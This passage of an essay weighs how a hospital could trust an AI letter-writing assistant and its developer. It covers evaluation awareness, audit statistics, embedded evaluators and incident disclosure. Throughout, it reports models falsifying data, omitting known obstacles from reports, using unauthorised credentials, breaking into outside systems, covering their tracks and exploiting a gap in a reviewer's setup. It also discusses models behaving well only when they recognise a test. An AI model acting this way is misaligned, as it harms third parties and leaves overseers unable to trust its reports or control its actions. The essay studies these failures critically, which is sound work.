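|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

A recognition rate of 50% by itself only doubles the bound. The greater danger is that the model may recognise the most important tests most often. A test that offers a tempting chance to break a rule probably looks more artificial than a routine letter. If the assistant recognised all 50 of the tests with a failed address and none of the other 2,950, the overall rate would be under 2%, but the hospital would have learned nothing about what the assistant does when an address really fails.

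Apollo likewise concluded that the low rates of data falsification it found in Astra weren't substantial evidence about the model either way, given Astra's high evaluation awareness and the only three days Apollo had for testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three would put the rate below 0.015%.

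OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by making its test look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so Astra may well have noticed signs of a test. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real version from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. After OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the better evidence that Astra improved, though it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

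### What a failed test shows

Failing a test is usually stronger evidence than passing one, because an assistant that hides its bad conduct will pass, while a dependable one has little reason to fail. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that account is right, OpenAI learned from the tests, before customers had to rely on the model, that it might not keep a commitment.

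A failed test can also mislead if the model breaks rules only because it knows the situation is simulated. During AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether the situation was real and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that a situation is simulated, its 29.2% result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems.

But a model can also be wrong about what is real. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An assistant that cancels appointments only when it believes the patients are fictional will eventually cancel a real patient's appointment.

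OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's summary of its tests. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend. But it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. The hospital should worry about that last result, because if an assistant doesn't mention that an address failed, ward staff will think the letter has arrived.

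thezvi argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be right, but it depends on how much awareness changes a model's conduct, which the scores don't reveal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has been cautious about this as well. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", as Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports.

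### Whether unusual conditions excuse the failures

A defender of these models could say that the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards, asked the agents to hack something, and in some cases chosen nearly impossible tasks. Anthropic's agents also had false information about where they were. Nobody will ask a hospital assistant that writes letters to break into anything. Anthropic also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe as the original four.

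This is a good reason not to expect an attack in 29.2% of discharge letters, but a much weaker reason to expect no violations at all, because researchers have found them in more ordinary work. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for conduct that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read workplace messages using a credential that nobody had authorised it to use. The hospital's equivalent might be an assistant that reads the pharmacy's inbox to find out why a letter went out twice.

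These 34 flags came from 54,218 tasks, a rate of 0.063%. At the same rate, 10,000 letters a day would include about six serious violations. Coding at an AI company is very different from writing letters, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, but even very rare violations can add up to a number that matters.

Some of the unusual conditions also have ordinary counterparts. In AISI's simulations, earlier attempts had failed and the agent came across a route nobody had mentioned. The assistant could face the same combination when a pharmacy's address fails twice and it finds it can log in to another system. Astra worked around barriers in 19% of OpenAI's office tests, which mostly involved low stakes and didn't ask it to hack anything, though OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that might have stopped it.

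Rare conditions also arise regularly when a system is used at scale. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 letters would come up about every ten days across the 50 hospitals. An unusual test may also affect people who have nothing to do with it. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security.

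Ordinary use can reveal problems that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of one Anthropic model emerged only after a 24-hour safety review, when employees were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them.

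The defender is right that rates from extreme tests don't carry over to the ward. But showing that the ward is safe requires measuring conduct there, including when something goes wrong.

### Evidence about conduct that nobody watches

For letters, the hospital can largely avoid the problem of the assistant recognising tests by choosing which letters to check after they have been sent. If a computer picks them at random, the assistant can't behave well only on the letters that someone will read. If auditors found no violations in 3,000 letters chosen this way, that would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate for all letters in that period, including those nobody checked. This works only if the assistant can't influence the draw or alter the records, and the auditors can recognise violations.

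Random checks find failures only after the harm is done, so the hospital should first have doctors approve the assistant's drafts, then let it send messages to a few fixed addresses, and extend its authority further only as more checks find no failures. Random checks also provide little evidence about rare situations. To test those, staff would have to plant failed addresses and missing replies in the normal flow of work, and compare how often the assistant mentions a test in the planted cases and in real ones.

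The hospital should also ask whether the evaluation would catch an assistant that ought to fail. Testers could check this by training some assistants to break rules only when they expect not to be checked, then measuring how many the evaluation catches. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that their own assistant behaves this way, and that the evaluation passes 95% of dependable assistants. If it catches 90% of the undependable ones, a pass lowers the managers' estimate from 10% to about 1.2%. If it catches only 20%, a pass lowers the estimate to 8.6%, a reduction that hardly justifies the cost of the test.

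This works only if the assistants that testers train resemble those that go wrong on their own. AISI based its simulation on past incidents, and it calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. Evidence from a model's internals might help, because it doesn't require a tester to think of the right situation first.

No number of clean tests can support a commitment that the assistant will never send an unapproved message, because the failure rate allowed by the rule of three never reaches zero. The hospital would do better to have separate software that blocks every message until a doctor approves it. The hospital would then be trusting that software, and should test whether the assistant tries to get around it. In OpenAI's test with a blocked action, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations were retries of much the same action, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in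 the reviewer's setup.

When a company updates an AI system that a hospital uses, the hospital has to start counting clean results again from zero. It will know to do that only if the company tells it about the update.

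## What makes an AI developer trustworthy

The company decides whether to tell the hospital about an update. Testing the assistant can't show what the company will decide, so the managers need evidence about the company itself.

### Three problems in one

In *Trust in AI*, Shen uses the term *human-AI-human trust* for cases where someone deals with an AI system that another person or a company controls. He splits it into three problems. If a hospital uses a company's AI assistant, for example, the company has to judge whether it can trust the assistant. The hospital has to judge the same thing, usually from different evidence, and also whether it can trust the company.

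A hospital can trust an AI assistant without fully trusting the company that runs it. The hospital and the company might both have read thousands of the assistant's drafts without finding errors and agree that it is accurate, while the hospital doubts that the company will keep running that model once a cheaper one is available.

Shen notes that strong trust between people lets users skip the hard work of assessing an AI system. A small clinic that can't pay anyone to read 3,000 drafts will probably rely on such trust. It then depends on the company's competence as well as its honesty, because an honest company can still make mistakes and pass them on to the clinic.

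Evidence about a company is also harder to collect than evidence about a system. A tester can give a system the same record 1,000 times and compare the results, but can't rerun a company's decision about whom to tell after it found a breach. A company makes few such decisions, and it may have a new owner by the time it makes the next one.

### A company that shares your interests

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that people are trustworthy when their own interests include yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going and so has a selfish reason to look after the other person. This account suits companies because it doesn't require them to have feelings. If the hospital pays every year and can leave, the company has a reason to care whether the letters are right.

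A hospital's future business gives an AI company a reason to be careful, but the strength of that reason depends on what the hospital can find out. Suppose the company could save $1 million by skipping some security tests, but would lose $5 million in future profit if the hospital found out and left. Skipping the tests would lose the company money on average only if the chance of discovery were above 20%. If there were also an even chance that a rival would win the contract anyway, the expected future profit would fall to $2.5 million, and the chance of discovery would have to be above 40%.

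So competition gives the hospital somewhere else to go, but it can also make the company less sure of keeping the hospital's business, and therefore less willing to spend money protecting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he likes to daydream about them. He wants them to stay, so he respects the interests they would notice him neglecting, but he ignores their interest in not being daydreamed about because they don't know he does it. An AI company could easily do the same. It might correct a model that recommends wrong drug doses because customers notice those errors, yet neglect their privacy because they can't see who reads the logs.

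Hardin's account also leaves out people with whom the company has no relationship to maintain. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and could have done so whether or not Hugging Face was a customer. The hospital's patients don't choose the company either, and they can't easily switch to another during their stay.

### Competence, honesty and reliability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable, and whether others can assess the evidence for this. She wants people to trust those who deserve it, rather than to trust more in general. She says publishing a lot of information isn't enough, because most people may have no way to judge it.

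A company with competitors has good reason to show that it is competent, because competence attracts customers. It has much less reason to be honest about its failures, and customers learn how reliable it is mainly when keeping its word goes against its interests. The company also chooses much of the evidence others use to judge it. AI companies often mention outside tests in the reports that accompany new models but give few details of how the testers reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

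Outside evaluations are weaker evidence when they are rushed. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even if a company is honest about what outside evaluators found, they can't have found very much in four days.

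The two accounts work best together. Hardin's suggests that the managers should be most suspicious where the company's interests diverge from the patients', and they can use O'Neill's to decide what to ask for in those cases.

### Whether a company can take back a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it couldn't meet the policy's safety standards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

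Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The case against the change is that a pledge to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close, and the new condition removes the pledge then. Suppose the hospital's supplier had promised to switch off the assistant if it couldn't secure the records, and then added "unless our competitors are still selling theirs". The managers would wonder what the promise still committed the supplier to, and they would have to take the supplier's word for how far ahead it was.

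Anthropic may still be right about the consequences. If so, the original pledge was a mistake, and keeping a harmful promise just to look reliable would be a poor way to earn trust. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A company that makes a promise without considering the most obvious reason to break it has shown poor judgement about promises, even if it is right to withdraw the promise later.

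Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, and may not break trust at all. On Hawley's commitment account, trustworthy people avoid commitments they won't meet, so giving one up in advance can even be a sign of trustworthiness. The policy had also always said it could be amended, so nobody could reasonably have thought that all of it was permanent.

But someone who makes a promise can't normally release herself from it. If a friend promises you a lift home, it's up to you, not her, to call it off. Anthropic made its pledge to the public, so nobody could release it. Some people had presumably relied on the pledge, perhaps by taking a job at Anthropic or by deciding that a law was less urgent.

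The announcement therefore protects Anthropic's honesty more than its reliability. People who read the new policy know what to expect and can stop relying on the old pledge before it lapses. They also have reason to trust the next pledge less, since Anthropic has shown that it may withdraw one when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. How much less they should trust it depends on how much notice they got and whether they could still make other arrangements. The hospital would find a year's notice that the company will stop deleting its logs a nuisance, but a day's notice close to a betrayal.

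### Telling people what went wrong

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal happened in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The agent took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from a system belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*.

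OpenAI responded that the agent accessed no individual medical records. It also says it has since tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring, paused some training and testing of its most capable models, and introduced a framework for publicly reporting examples of its models' misconduct. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access linked to its systems, and that the company says a notification doesn't always mean anyone accessed confidential information.

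All of this matters, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited to tell the government. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Under the European GDPR, an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. That rule doesn't cover aggregate statistics in Australia, but it shows that lawmakers consider three days a workable deadline for a first report.

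The stolen credentials made prompt disclosure especially important. An agency that doesn't know someone has copied its passwords has no reason to change them, and it may not be able to find out for itself. The security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. When most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs, the people affected depend on the developer to tell them.

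OpenAI could have sent a short warning within a day or two of the discovery, even if some of it later turned out to be mistaken. The warning could have said, "One of our agents may have copied credentials from this system in June, so please replace them while we investigate." OpenAI could fairly say that it was investigating many incidents at once and that a hasty warning might have been wrong, but those reasons would only justify leaving the details for a later message.

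A trustworthy developer would also have noticed sooner that its agent was on someone else's system. The agent was there in June, and this developer didn't find out until August. This is a failure of competence rather than honesty, and better reporting rules wouldn't fix it. The developer also owed Australia an account of what the agent was supposed to be doing, copies of the relevant logs, and help with the cost of cleaning up.

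The hospital could put most of this in its contract. If the assistant sends a record to the wrong place, the company should tell the hospital within 72 hours of finding out, say which patients it affects, and keep the logs that show what happened.

### Claims that other people can check

In 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that companies were publishing ethical principles that outsiders had no way to hold them to. The paper, whose lead author Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed ways for developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning claims specific enough that evidence and argument can show how likely they are to be true. For example, "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to verify, but a hospital can check the claim "We delete your hospital's logs after 30 days, and your auditor can inspect the deletion records."

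Their proposals fell into three groups:

- institutions, such as outside audits, teams that try to make a system fail, rewards for people who report faults, and shared records of incidents
- software, such as audit trails and better interpretability
- hardware, such as secure chips and precise measurement of how much computing power a project uses

Audits have received the most attention since then. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, so only customers, employees and voters can penalize a company for ignoring it.

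The nonprofit Fathom has proposed that the government license *independent verification organisations*, which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria (CNBC, 2026). Two members of Congress put the idea into a bill in July 2026, and in September California's governor signed two bills on such organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both California bills. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

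### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has roughly the same access inside an AI company as an employee. Embedded evaluators can see things that someone who tests only the finished model can't, such as a warning a manager overruled or a test the company ran but left out of its report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access".

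On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study models' behaviour and internals. The table shows what the four will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to freely |
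| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

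OpenAI says that the assessors can get source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This is real access, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

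OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot, which starts in early December, with a fuller assessment in 2027.

That answer is inadequate because Altman promised more than a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments and calls all four choices good, but notes that OpenAI described them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Anthropic at least said it was changing its pause pledge, so people knew to stop relying on it. If OpenAI has given up on employee-like access, it should say so, and if it hasn't, it could give a date.

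Publication rules matter as much as access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

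Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are missing, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. That is still worth knowing, especially if it happens often. Transluce has similar protection because it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The restriction on internal models is harder to defend. Companies have good reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will know if an internal model is dangerous, but the public will have to trust it to act.

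*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, and it does no harm as long as it has a fixed end. It makes less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, since publishing that doesn't help anyone exploit it.

### Who pays the evaluators

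Anthropic's first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, this access is much closer to an employee's than anything OpenAI has announced.

But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators have objected to such ties in an open letter, arguing that a firm assessing an AI company from the inside should do no other major business with it. The press releases announcing the partnership didn't mention the potential conflict of interest, and when NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to those releases.

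The usual warning about such arrangements is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything like this, but if it publishes a favourable report, readers won't know whether the report reflects Anthropic's safety work or Accenture's interest in keeping a partner happy.

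Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding evaluators, and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It is also discussing pilots in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds.

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its assessments. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It gets free use of the companies' models, and it says that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. After METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

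Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who work on site. Goodfire is a harder case. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Mowshowitz lets readers judge Goodfire's motives, but says the arrangement seems a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

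OpenAI has mostly given limited access to assessors with few financial ties to it, while Anthropic has promised broad access to an assessor with strong financial ties to Anthropic. Access and independence are each worth less without the other, because an assessor with limited access may miss problems and one with financial ties may have a reason to overlook them.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. If each company paid 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, the leading ones would contribute about $10 million to $50 million each. They also suggest rotating assessors so that none grows too close to one company. This would remove most of the pressure that fees put on assessors, but a company could still refuse access to an assessor it disliked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR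 that the companies currently "have all the bargaining power". He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

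OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. When they published an open letter a week later, OpenAI added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never fired anyone, including these three, for raising safety concerns. It declined to give more detail because it generally keeps employment matters private.

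The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

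Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing other people or confidential work. Or the researchers may have described everything that happened, in which case they have no way to answer an accusation of an unspecified breach. It would help if both sides let someone independent see the evidence and publish a conclusion, even a short one.

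The effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who is right, though. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outside groups. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR could end her career will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules about what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. The list of approved employees is a kind of rule, but it mostly protects the people OpenAI has already chosen.

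### Whether checking replaces trust

Someone might object that this checking has nothing to do with trust. If the hospital can verify the company's claims, it doesn't need to trust the company, and if it can't, it has to take the auditor's certificate on faith too. Someone who secretly follows the driver home doesn't trust him, so perhaps a customer who sends in auditors doesn't trust the developer.

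The objection is right about some claims. If the hospital deletes patients' names before it sends a record, it doesn't have to trust the company not to misuse the names.

The hospital can't check most claims itself, so it has to trust a verifier. O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that a chain of guarantees is no use, however long, unless it ends with a source people can trust. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how long the chain can get. METR sent two of its own staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, for six days on site. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote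 that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) A reader who trusts the findings is therefore trusting METR and, indirectly, the AI agents it partly relied on.

Relying on an outside verifier instead of the developer is still worthwhile if the verifier is easier to judge. METR, for example, makes narrower claims than OpenAI does, has less to gain from a favourable answer, and publishes its methods and some of its weaknesses. One dishonest report can also ruin its reputation, whereas a company with a popular product might survive several.

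Using more than one assessor helps only if they don't miss the same things. If two independent assessors would each catch a false claim 80% of the time, at least one will catch it 96% of the time. But if both rely on documents the company selected, and it left out the one that matters, the second assessor adds nothing. This is a good reason to let assessors choose what to examine. It also suggests that four assessors with separate tasks don't give OpenAI's customers four checks on the same claim.

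Assessors visit for six weeks or four months, but the company makes decisions all year. No contract or audit plan can anticipate all of them, so customers have to trust the company with some discretion, as parents trust a babysitter. Verification gives customers a better reason to do so. If assessors would report a decline in the company's conduct, and customers would respond to the report, then customers' trust depends on how trustworthy the company actually is. That kind of trust is warranted, and most customers couldn't achieve it on their own.

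### The record that would justify trust

A hospital judging an AI developer should give the most weight to conduct that an untrustworthy company would be unlikely to imitate, such as delaying a profitable release because the model failed a test, or reporting a breach that nobody else had noticed. Both can lose the developer a lot of money, whereas publishing a page of principles costs almost nothing.

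A useful record would cover several years and include:

- a dated list of the company's commitments, showing which it kept, broke, changed or withdrew, and how much notice it gave
- the date on which the company discovered each serious incident, and the date on which it told the people affected
- reports from assessors it doesn't pay, including what they asked to see and what the company refused
- signs that staff can talk to those assessors, and that those who raised concerns still have their jobs or left on terms that both sides describe in the same way
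- evidence that the company corrected its mistakes, such as a later test showing that the same failure had become rarer

The managers should look hardest at occasions when keeping a commitment went against the company's interests. There won't be many. If a company had kept all ten such commitments, the hospital could rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, by the same reasoning as for clean drafts. Even that assumes the ten were fairly independent, and promises that a company makes under one chief executive probably aren't.

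A company with millions of users and no reported incidents deserves some suspicion, because it has either been very lucky or isn't reporting them. A company that has reported several incidents quickly and in detail may well be the better choice, provided that it doesn't keep reporting the same problem.

No developer can show the managers much of this yet. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will finish in January 2027 at the earliest, and embedded evaluation is only a few months old. A hospital that wants to start sooner can reduce how much it has to trust the company. It can send the company only the parts of a record that a letter needs, write deadlines for reporting incidents into the contract, and keep its old way of producing letters working so that it can switch back.
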